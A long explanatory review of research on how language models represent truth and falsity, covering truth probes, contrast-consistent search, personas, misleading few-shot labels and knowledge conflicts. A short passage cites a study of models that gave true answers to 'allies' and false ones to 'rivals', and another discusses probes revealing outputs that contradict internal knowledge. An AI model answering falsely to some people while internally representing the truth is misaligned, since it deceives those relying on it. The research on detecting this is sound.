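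The researchers then trained networks in which every part could change, including the attention and the lists of numbers that represent each word. Their main runs used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and text that was 99% true. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the network had memorised the facts. It completed over 99% of true examples correctly, and gave the stored answer almost as high a probability when the first pair was false as when it was true.

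The truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after the network had seen about a million examples, roughly 10,000 of them random. At about the same time, the network began to give the stored answer a lower probability after a false pair. For thousands of batches before that, it had stored the answers needed to recognise a false context but had not used them to do so.

The trained networks resembled the simplified one in important ways. Attention averaged the first subject and its attribute with roughly equal weight. A subject and its correct attribute were nearly opposite along the main direction in which words varied, so the average of a true pair was close to zero. A probe could separate true from false only after normalisation, as the theorem suggests.

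The signal also depended on the size of the network. Networks with only 32 numbers in each hidden state never developed a usable one. With 64 or more, probes at the second subject reached an AUC between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the size of the network and the number of facts. (AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In four out of five runs with three-layer networks, the mismatch signal appeared at the first attribute instead, and a later layer copied it to the second subject.

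### When every statement is true

With 99.9% true text, the signal still appears, but later. With 100% true text, the simplified network still develops the signal and becomes less confident after a false pair, even though its training data contained no false pairs. The fully trained network does not develop the signal in this case.

The difference comes from the attention. The simplified network averages over all the tokens, so France and Paris always enter the hidden state at "Japan", and the network can remove them only by cancelling them. A network that can adjust its attention can remove them more easily by attending only to "Japan". Ravfogel and colleagues calculate that on true text the first update to the attention shifts it towards "Japan". Once the network ignores the first pair, it can't detect that the pair is false. They acknowledge that this calculation doesn't explain why the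 signal persists when a small share of the text is false. Presumably the occasional random example makes it useful to attend to the first pair.

According to the entropy calculation, tracking truth does not improve prediction when 100% of the text is true. The fully trained network doesn't track truth in this case, but the simplified network still has a truth signal. This complicates the argument from prediction loss, because finding such a signal inside a trained model is not enough to show that prediction required it.

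### From invented facts to Llama

The researchers next used sentences from *CounterFact*, a collection of simple factual statements, such as which language a person speaks or where someone was born. They made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same kind, and joined statements into pairs that were either both true or both false. They trained small transformers with feed-forward layers on these pairs, again with 99% true text. As before, the networks memorised the facts, then developed a linear truth signal, then became less certain after false statements. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer could separate true from false statements almost perfectly.

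Each of these networks learned only one relation, however, such as where people work. The experiments therefore don't show whether a network that learns about capitals, languages and employers would use one feature for all of them, which is the question that matters most for the strongest version of the claim. Ravfogel and colleagues leave this to future work.

The researchers also tested a large model, Llama 3 8B, on statements about which language a person speaks. In this test, two false sentences beforehand made the right answer about 4.5 times less probable than two true ones did. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The researchers then steered the model at layer 11, where the probe worked best, by adding three times the truth direction at every token. This tended to make the right answer more probable, even after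 false sentences.

Llama has a direction that separates true from false statements, and changing the hidden state along it affects the model's predictions. It is less clear whether this change makes the model treat the context as true. In the small network, the signal for a true context also makes the network more confident in its stored facts. A direction in Llama that only raised confidence would also make the right answer more probable. Telling these explanations apart would require cases where a true context should make the stored answer less likely, such as when a player in a game of opposites truthfully explains the rules.

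### Whether large models take the same route

Ravfogel and colleagues call their mechanism "one, and probably not a unique" way for a truth signal to arise, and think it unlikely that real language models use the same one. Their experiment with Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training snapshots, gives some reasons for this view. They gave the model true or false statements from CounterFact as context, then measured how often it completed a further fact correctly, how well a probe could tell whether the context was true or false, and how much more uncertain the model was after false context (measured as a difference in entropy).

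| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Like the small networks, Pythia learns facts somewhat before it develops the signal, but the two phases overlap heavily, and there is no sudden change like the one at 7,500 batches. The researchers suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. This counts against that specific mechanism, though the general idea of comparing a statement with a stored fact could still be right.

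In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied 14 small models and found that attention contributes more than the feed-forward layers to the truth direction at the depth where it is easiest to read. In one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.94 on familiar facts that the model could reproduce. The AUC was 0.79 on CounterFact, where the model could complete only 32% of a sample of the facts. This drop is consistent with a signal that depends on stored facts, although the two sets of statements also differ in other ways.

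Other findings fit less well with it. In the small network, the stored link from France to Paris both predicts "Paris" and supplies half of the cancellation that marks "Rome" as false. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether large models reuse their facts like this. They followed 230 facts through 105 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering a question and judging whether a statement is true. If the model reused its facts, then once it could retrieve a fact in one format and was generally competent in another, it should have been able to retrieve the fact in the second format too. In 47.9% of cases it couldn't.

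Related models also contained small sets of components that the model relied on for a particular fact in one format but hardly at all in the others. Switching off such a set in one 7-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%, and no other result fell by more than 8%. A model that can complete "The capital of France is" may therefore be unable to use that fact to judge that "Rome" is wrong. But these tests measure explicit verdicts, and a hidden state might encode the mismatch even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it.

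Even the order of learning can reverse. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight models that had already finished their original training. All eight could judge whether a statement of a new fact was correct before they could reliably produce the fact. Elhelo and colleagues, by contrast, followed a model from the start of its training and found that the ability to judge statements emerged late. A possible explanation is that models acquire a general ability to judge statements slowly, but can then apply it to new facts quickly. The small networks show only the slow acquisition because they learn a fixed set of facts once.

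Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A network that judged a statement only by subtracting it from its own prediction would have rejected the old answer, so these models must be doing something else, at least when asked to judge a statement.

A model may not keep the ability to tell truth from falsehood once it has learned it. Wen and colleagues tested OLMo 3 on surprising truths and common misconceptions throughout its training. The model kept switching between relying on what is true and relying on what sounds true, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. A single further training step hardly changed its behaviour on their tests, so the switches weren't noise from individual updates. The study measured only outputs, so it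 doesn't show whether the truth signal itself vanished or the model merely stopped using it. In the one-layer networks trained on CounterFact, the signal itself fluctuated, with the probe's accuracy rising early, dipping and then rising again.

The falsehoods were also unusually easy for the small networks to detect. In that corpus, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows a subject in training. If 99% of the examples had paired Australia with Sydney, the network would have stored Sydney, and "Australia, Canberra" would have failed to cancel. Random errors can't cause this, because they are spread over hundreds of attributes and no single wrong attribute becomes common.

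Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, shows how much a model's preference for correct solutions depends on whether the errors in its training text are consistent. Krestnikov trained small transformers on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, and none of the smaller models preferred the correct solution either. Many human misconceptions are closer to the consistent kind. For example,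 people who get Australia's capital wrong mostly say Sydney.

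## Whether the signal tracks truth, the source or common opinion

A falsity signal that compares statements with the most common answer in the training text fails where that answer is wrong, as it might be for Australia's capital. On most other statements the most common answer is also right, so this signal would give the same results as one that tracks truth. Probes can similarly learn any property that coincides with truth in their training examples.

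*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested models that gave true answers to allies and false ones to rivals. With allies, the true answer was always the one the model was supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned to detect either property. On trials with rivals, where the prescribed answer was false, this probe ranked false answers above true ones almost every time (AUC 0.006), so it had learned to detect the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, which shows that the hidden states encoded which answer was true in both.

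### Five properties that usually coincide

A signal that separates "The capital of France is Paris" from "The capital of France is Rome" might track truth, meaning whether the statement matches the world. It might also track one of four other properties, each of which differs from truth on some statements:

| Property | What it measures | A statement on which it differs from truth |
|---|---|---|
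| Reliability of the source | How often this author writes true statements | "Apollo 11 launched in July 1969", in a newsletter that denies the Moon landings (true, from an unreliable source) |
| Common opinion | What most people would say | "Bats are blind" (false, but widely believed) |
| Likelihood of the wording | How probable these words are in this place | "The capital of France is not Ouagadougou" (true, but hardly anyone would write it) |
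| Familiarity | How much the training text said about the subject | "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" (familiar, but Holmes never existed) |

Even a signal for truth can only be as accurate as what the model has learned. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements detect whether the model represents a statement as true, and that representation may be wrong. In that study, the representation helped predict whether a model would retract an answer it had just given.

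### Consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues hoped to find truth without labels by using a property that they expected few other features to have: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the endings themselves no longer separate the two groups. A probe then converts each hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. If these numbers are $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", training minimises

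$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues reached 71.2% accuracy with this method, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which side is "true", so they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

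Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss fits any yes-or-no property of a question equally well. For example, if a probe sets $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and does the reverse for the rest, both terms of the loss are zero. A probe that tracks truth can't achieve a lower loss than this, so the property a probe learns depends on which is most prominent in the hidden states.

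They then showed that, in practice, the probes can detect properties other than truth. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described someone called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and said at random that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third test, on classifying articles by topic, the prompt described Alice's position only in general terms, but almost half the probes still learned her answers for articles about companies.

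If Alice thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative, so her opinions are as consistent as the truth. The same goes for majority opinion or a fictional character's beliefs. A test of consistency under negation therefore cannot separate truth from what someone believes. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the models' hidden states, they found two large groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, but they still found a smaller division between positive and negative reviews within each group.

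In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on political claims that a fact-checking website had rated. The prompt asked either whether a claim was correct or which political side it came from. Most of the methods, including ones that use no labels and a probe trained with labels on easier material, picked up the political side whichever question the prompt asked.

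### What a human would call true

When the method came out, Burns guessed that existing models represent roughly what a human would say is true and nothing beyond that. Burns gave a probability of 75–80% to the hypothesis that far more capable models would also represent their own assessment of what is true, counting cases where developers would first have to adjust the model's prompt or training. For example, a prompt might list questions too hard for any human, each followed by the right answer. A model that can work out such answers should predict that the next one will be right too, which requires it to represent that the earlier ones were right.

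If a model did have one feature for human opinion and another for its own verdict, we could distinguish them using questions that no human can answer. On those questions, the human-opinion feature should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's own verdict should be near 0% or 100%.

Burns also acknowledged that a model might be able to answer a hard question and still not compute whether a given sentence about it is true, because that computation rarely helps predict text. The entropy calculation supports this worry. Training rewards a truth signal only to the extent that the signal improves prediction of the training text, which contains very few lists of correct answers to questions that people can't answer.

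One critic argues that a model trained only to predict human text contains nothing but simulations of people. On this view, the closest thing to truth inside it would be the pooled opinion of humanity, before any adjustment for who is speaking. A counterexample given in reply is a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children all say they want the cookies in the kitchen. Their father has already eaten them, so a good predictor should continue the story with an empty plate, even though all the children believe the cookies are there. According to the same reply, it is also simpler to keep one account of reality and store each story or lie as a small deviation from it than to learn a separate account for every kind of text.

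The cookie story shows that a predictor has to separate the facts from what the characters think. But the narrator supplies the facts, as in the story of the stolen ring, so a model could make this distinction without going beyond human opinion. Reports of surprising results are better evidence against the critic. When a drug that most doctors expected to work fails its trial, the published figures depend on the drug's actual effect, and a model that predicted those figures better than the doctors did could achieve a lower loss.

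Some direct evidence also suggests that models represent opinion and truth separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they did not believe. The direction separating these two groups was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. If the truth direction tracked the opinions of that era, it would have separated the two groups. The truth direction could still track present-day opinion, which rejects most of the old errors and agrees with the truth far more often.

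### Truthful and untruthful kinds of author

A model might instead track how reliable the source is. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) propose that a model can connect truths about vaccines with truths about economics, even though no author writes the truth about everything, because truthful authors resemble each other. Newspapers and health agencies tend to write formally and to agree on certain facts, so a model can group them as one kind of author and conspiracy websites as another. Joshi and colleagues call these groups the truthful and untruthful personas. They predict that a model will infer the persona from its context, and that this will work across topics only if truthful authors in the training text share features.

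To test the first prediction, they gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They trained a probe to predict whether an answer would be truthful from the model's hidden state before the answer began. The probe reached an F1 score of about 65% (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). Its score was at chance on the instruction that preceded every question and rose as the model read the question. It also beat chance within five of the six largest categories of question, so it wasn't only detecting the topic.

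The model had not yet given an answer at that point, so the probe could not have been detecting a mismatch between the answer and a stored fact. Joshi and colleagues think the probe picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it. "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" has the tone of a conspiracy website and a false premise. A model could detect the tone without any stored facts about vaccines, but it would need the relevant fact to detect that the premise is false. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

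Next, the researchers trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The training and test questions shared no facts, so the training could not have taught the model the test answers.

| Further training | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (rated by a model) | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (rated by humans) | Truthful answers, other misconceptions (rated by humans) |
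|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Training on trivia produced no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. Learning to say "no" might explain part of it, because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. The set of other misconceptions was meant to check for such shortcuts. On that set, truthful training raised the model's score by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure. Untruthful training lowered it by 24 points. The evidence that a general tendency carries over to new material is therefore stronger for untruthfulness than for truthfulness.

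To test the second prediction, the researchers trained small transformers on equations that each began with the author's name. Each of the four operators had two possible meanings, such as adding and subtracting, and the researchers randomly designated one as true. In one corpus, authors A and B nearly always used the true meanings and C nearly always used the false ones. In another, A, B and C were each mostly right about two operators and wrong about the other two, in different combinations. Both corpora also included authors D to G, who used only three of the operators. G was mostly right about all three and D was mostly wrong.

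The researchers then asked the networks to predict how D to G would use the fourth operator. In the corpus with a truthful group, the network predicted true answers for G and false ones for D. In the other corpus, it predicted false answers for G. G's record most resembled A's, and A was wrong about the fourth operator.

These networks generalised based on similarities between authors, as the persona hypothesis predicts. But the researchers had assigned the label "true" at random, so the network would have turned out the same with the labels swapped, as with Andreas's encyclopedia. Joshi and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether models have learned truthfulness robustly, because the features that the model uses to group authors may be superficial.

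Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks on text with no names or stylistic cues. The networks detected false text by comparing an answer with a stored fact, so a falsity signal doesn't need a persona with a recognisable style. A large model could easily have both kinds of signal, but they would respond to different text. A persona signal could respond to a conspiracy website's headline before the site had said anything false, and could miss a wrong capital city in an encyclopedia. A comparison with stored facts would catch the wrong capital but would not respond to the headline unless it contained a false claim.

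### When falsehood is consistent

In Krestnikov's experiments, nothing in the prompt indicated whether the correct or the wrong solution to a maths problem would follow. The experiments therefore test whether a model favours the correct solution when it has no information about the source. They can't test whether a model represents a false context as false, because the prompt doesn't contain one.

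The score is the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gives to that solution and to every wrong one the error-generating program could have written, an average of twelve wrong solutions per problem. For each problem, the training text contained only one of these errors, which appeared as often as the correct solution. A model that reproduced those frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two, so the baseline is 50%. With random errors, only the largest of the main models beat the baseline, scoring 59.0%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of different sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%.

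The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable, so the scores just below 50% don't mean that models prefer the false rule. When both solutions had the same length, the correct one scored between 46.7% and 49.3%.

An earlier version of the study measured how often a model gave the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. For random errors, the largest of the main models did so 87.4% of the time. However, a model can score highly on this measure without favoring truth. If a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and can't predict which of twelve errors will appear, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, even though correct and wrong solutions are equally probable overall.

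This invalidated the study's main evidence. When Krestnikov raised the number of competing false rules from one to two, the share of comparisons won by the correct solution rose from 47% to 79%. The increase seemed to show that models favour whichever body of statements they can compress most. On the corrected measure, the share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

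A later experiment found that models preferred the truth less when they could better predict the errors in their training text. It kept the set of possible errors fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and varied the method of choosing among them. When the choice was random, models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability. When one digit in the problem determined the error, a learnable pattern, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, a pattern the models failed to learn, the share stayed above 50%.

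The models with the learnable pattern still gave the correct solution more probability than the error that the pattern selected. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct solution received 65.1% of the probability assigned to those two answers. The correct solution's share of all the probability was below 50% in these models because they also gave probability to errors that the pattern would not have selected. The low share may therefore reflect more uncertainty about the arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false pattern, but Krestnikov's saved results can't distinguish these explanations.

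The finding about consistent rules also has an exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and the rest of the working was correct, the correct solution received 55.6% in the largest of the main models. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

The result for consistent rules seems to carry over to ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons. Each original had a single altered version, so the flaw in the pairwise measure doesn't affect this result. When false solutions to the maths problems outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, models preferred the false ones in 72% of comparisons.

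Now suppose that the altered paragraphs came from an alternative encyclopedia with its own title on every page. A predictor that read the title could look up the matching set of facts and continue either encyclopedia correctly. Let $S$ be the source and $T$ be whether its statements are true. Once the predictor knows $S$, learning $T$ doesn't reduce its uncertainty about the next word:

$$H(\text{next}\mid\text{text},S,T)=H(\text{next}\mid\text{text},S)$$

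The predictor needs a label for the alternative encyclopedia, but that label could work like the one for French text. It would select the other set of facts without marking them as false. The same applies to astrology columns, Norse myths and any other falsehoods whose authors agree with each other. Random errors, however, provide no second set of facts to learn, so the useful label is one that reduces confidence in the stored answers, which is much closer to marking the text as false.

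Few real falsehoods are as self-contained as those in the alternative encyclopedia. An author who thinks that Tokyo is the capital of France will eventually write about flight times or the Eiffel Tower, and the mistake will contradict facts that the author and everyone else accept. A more general feature for falsity could help a model that tracks such contradictions, but Krestnikov's problems and paragraphs don't test whether it does.

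### True, false and neither

Some statements don't contradict anything a model has stored because it has no relevant facts. For example, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" names two places that don't exist. A signal that only measured support for a statement would treat this sentence like a false one, while a signal that measured contradiction would not.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models with invented sentences, alongside true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings. Ordinary true-or-false probes often confidently classified the invented sentences as true or false, even though the researchers had adapted the probes to return "neither" when uncertain.

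The sAwMIL probe uses every token of a statement, whereas most probes use only the last one. It has three classifiers, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, and each separates its own kind from the rest. A final step combines their scores into three probabilities and uses held-out statements to calibrate when the probe should give a single label. sAwMIL was more accurate than the binary probes and worked better on topics it had not been trained on.

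Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were nearly perpendicular, rather than opposite as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one scale. The effective number of dimensions that the two directions span, which would be 1 for a single scale and 2 for perpendicular directions, was 1.93 on average. Steering suggested that the models use the "true" direction. Adding it to the hidden state just before the end of a statement had different effects on the correct ending and on a random ending of the same length. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the kind of truth direction that Marks and Tegmark used.

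The third category may partly explain why the directions aren't opposite. Both classifiers also have to exclude the invented sentences, so if those sentences differ from all real ones in some further way, perhaps by containing unfamiliar names, both directions will point away from them. Earlier work had found a second dimension that depends on whether a sentence is negated, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) confirmed that truth and negation share a small set of directions. A falsity signal therefore needn't be a single number that runs from false to true.

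Every "neither" sentence used invented names, so the study could not separate having no truth value from being unfamiliar. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They estimated how familiar each type of statement was from the probability that 21 models gave to the final words. True statements ranked highest on average, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. True statements thus tend to be more familiar, even in carefully constructed test material. Using probability to estimate familiarity also makes familiarity hard to separate from likelihood.

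Dies and colleagues then retrained the sAwMIL probe with either the fictional or the invented statements relabelled as true, and measured the share of real truths that the probe had previously classified as true and now rejected. The median was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. In a separate test, they asked the models whether a real truth was correct after showing them 100 fictional or invented statements. For cities, the models rejected about half of the truths they had previously accepted after reading invented statements, compared with 27% after reading fictional ones.

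The two tests changed different things, so they do not establish that a model's internal truth signal is stable while its answers are not. Retraining the probe moved the boundary between the categories but left the hidden states unchanged. The probe was never given a true statement that followed a hundred invented ones. Its low rejection rates show that true statements remain easy to separate from others when the labels change, but the hidden states might still shift once the model reads a false context.

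## What happens inside a model given false examples or a false premise

Most of the probes described so far read a model's hidden states on single statements. To learn what a false context does, researchers put falsehoods in the prompt and follow the model's prediction from layer to layer. In the founding experiment of this kind, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (*Overthinking the Truth*, 2023) showed 11 models examples with the wrong labels. Those models are small and old by current standards (the largest had 20 billion parameters), but researchers still disagree about what the result means.

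### Examples with the wrong labels

Each prompt contained up to 40 short labelled texts, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by one more text for the model to label. In the misleading prompts, the researchers swapped the labels by a fixed rule, so every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. Across 14 sets of texts, the wrong labels cut the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 37.4%. On tasks with three or more labels, GPT-J came to favour the specific wrong label the rule prescribed, so it was following the rule and not just making random errors.

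To see where in the computation this happens, the researchers used the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

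LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation, $W_U$ is the table of weights that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Unlike a linear probe, the logit lens needs no training and reads only information already in the form the output uses, so a right answer found this way is stronger evidence than one found with a probe.

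In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the prompt were right or wrong. On all but two of the datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, which the researchers call the critical layer. After that, accuracy with wrong labels fell. Removing all the layers after layer 16 raised it from 37.4% to 47.7%.

| GPT-J | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with right labels |
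|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without late feed-forward layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Without late attention | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without either | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late attention is responsible for most of the change. But the truncated model still scores 16 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones, so the false examples had already hurt its predictions considerably by layer 16. GPT-J is also the most striking case. Cutting the late layers of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX raised its score by less than a point, which is within the margin of error. Llama 2 7B was more like GPT-J, and its predictions at layer 19 were better than its final predictions on all 14 datasets.

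### Heads that copy labels

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which picks out earlier tokens and carries information from them to the current one. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that look back from a new item to the labels of similar items. They scored each head on a toy task with three classes (vegetables, sports and animals) by

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} \text{Att}(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} \text{Att}(x, y_i)$$

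where $\text{Att}(x,y_i)$ is how much attention the head pays from the new item $x$ to the label $y_i$ of an earlier one, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. Suppose that the list labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asks about beet. A high-scoring head attends to the three labels after the vegetables and makes "sport" more probable. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, raised the score of the wrong label well above that of the right one, while random sets of five heads favoured neither. Switching off those five closed 38.9% of the gap between right and wrong examples, on average over the 14 datasets, and cost little accuracy when the examples were right.

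Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer but imitates the wrong one. They suggest that it copies in the late layers because whether an example is correct is a complex feature, which earlier layers have not yet computed.

But the score above doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. A head that attends from beet to garlic will copy "sport" from a misleading list and "vegetable" from an accurate one. For this to work, earlier layers must have represented beet and garlic as the same kind of thing, which would also explain why the copying happens late. The head doesn't need a representation that garlic is not a sport. On this reading, the experiment is a counterexample to the strongest claim about necessity, because a model can continue false text as its author would have by mimicry alone.

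As a control, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the meaningless labels A and B for film reviews. Early layers had beaten chance with the real words despite the misleading examples, but they didn't with A and B. The researchers infer that the model isn't just learning a new set of names and that the truth of the labels matters. The truth of the labels does matter, but the control isolates a stored association between enthusiastic reviews and the word "positive", which can supply the right answer before the examples take effect, without anything in the model marking the examples as wrong. Accuracy also fell in the late layers with A and B, although neither letter is a false description of a review.

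Late layers sometimes reduce accuracy even when every example is correct. In every model, stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most of the datasets. (The researchers also report that removing the late layers of GPT2-XL produced a net gain, but their averages show a slight loss, from 54.2% to 53.7%.) A drop in accuracy in the late layers is therefore poor evidence that a model has detected a falsehood and followed it anyway.

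GPT-J may still have a falsity signal, because the researchers did not probe for one and the five heads leave most of the gap unexplained. The labels were also wrong in a perfectly regular way. Like the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's maths problems, a regular error is a second pattern to learn, and copying works well on it. When only half the labels were wrong, switching off the same heads closed only about 15% of the gap.

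### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

The idea that a model knows one thing and outputs another also rests on cases where a probe finds the right answer but the model outputs a wrong one. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied what these disagreements consist of. They compared the answers of GPT-J and GPT2-XL with those of a linear probe on the last hidden state, using search-engine questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The prompts contained no false context, so the study tests what can be inferred from a probe, not how misleading text affects a model.

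| GPT-J's accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Linear probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways a probe can be more accurate than the model's output. In *confabulation*, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe gives the right one with low confidence. For example, when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, the model might give "yes" a probability of 90% while the probe gives "no" 55%. The probe is correct, but such a narrow margin hardly shows that it has uncovered knowledge. In *deception*, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. The researchers use the word for continuity with earlier work and don't mean that the model intends anything. In *heterogeneity*, each method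 is more accurate on a different group of questions, and the probe's group is larger.

Most of the disagreements between the probe and the model's outputs were confabulation or heterogeneity. The weighted average of the two supports heterogeneity, because it could beat the probe only if the outputs held information that the probe had missed. Deception was common only on CREAK, where GPT-J's own answers were no better than chance. This may not be real deception, because a model that misreads the question will also look as if it is hiding the answer, and the researchers suspect that their single prompt wording distorted the result.

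Liu and colleagues attribute the probe's advantage largely to better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right, but they don't give a percentage. Rescaling confidence alone can't change which of two answers ranks higher, so the claim must be that the probe ranks the right answer slightly higher on questions where the model's output is confidently wrong. The probe also benefited from training on labelled examples, which the model had not received. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ.

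### When the context contradicts a stored fact

A sentence that contradicts something the model has memorised is a more direct falsehood than a wrong label. For example, a prompt might contain "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. A model that has stored "Warsaw" then has two candidate answers.

There is good evidence that a model's hidden states encode a conflict between its context and its memory. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama 3 8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer it gave without one. A linear probe on the last token before the answer distinguished the two cases with about 90% accuracy. It was at chance in the earliest layers and best around layers 13 and 14. A second probe, which predicted whether the model's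 answer would follow the passage or its memory, kept improving until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues interpret this order to mean that the model detects the conflict first and chooses afterwards. In the 2026 study *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, linear probes also detected conflicts in models that reason about images as well as text, with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99.

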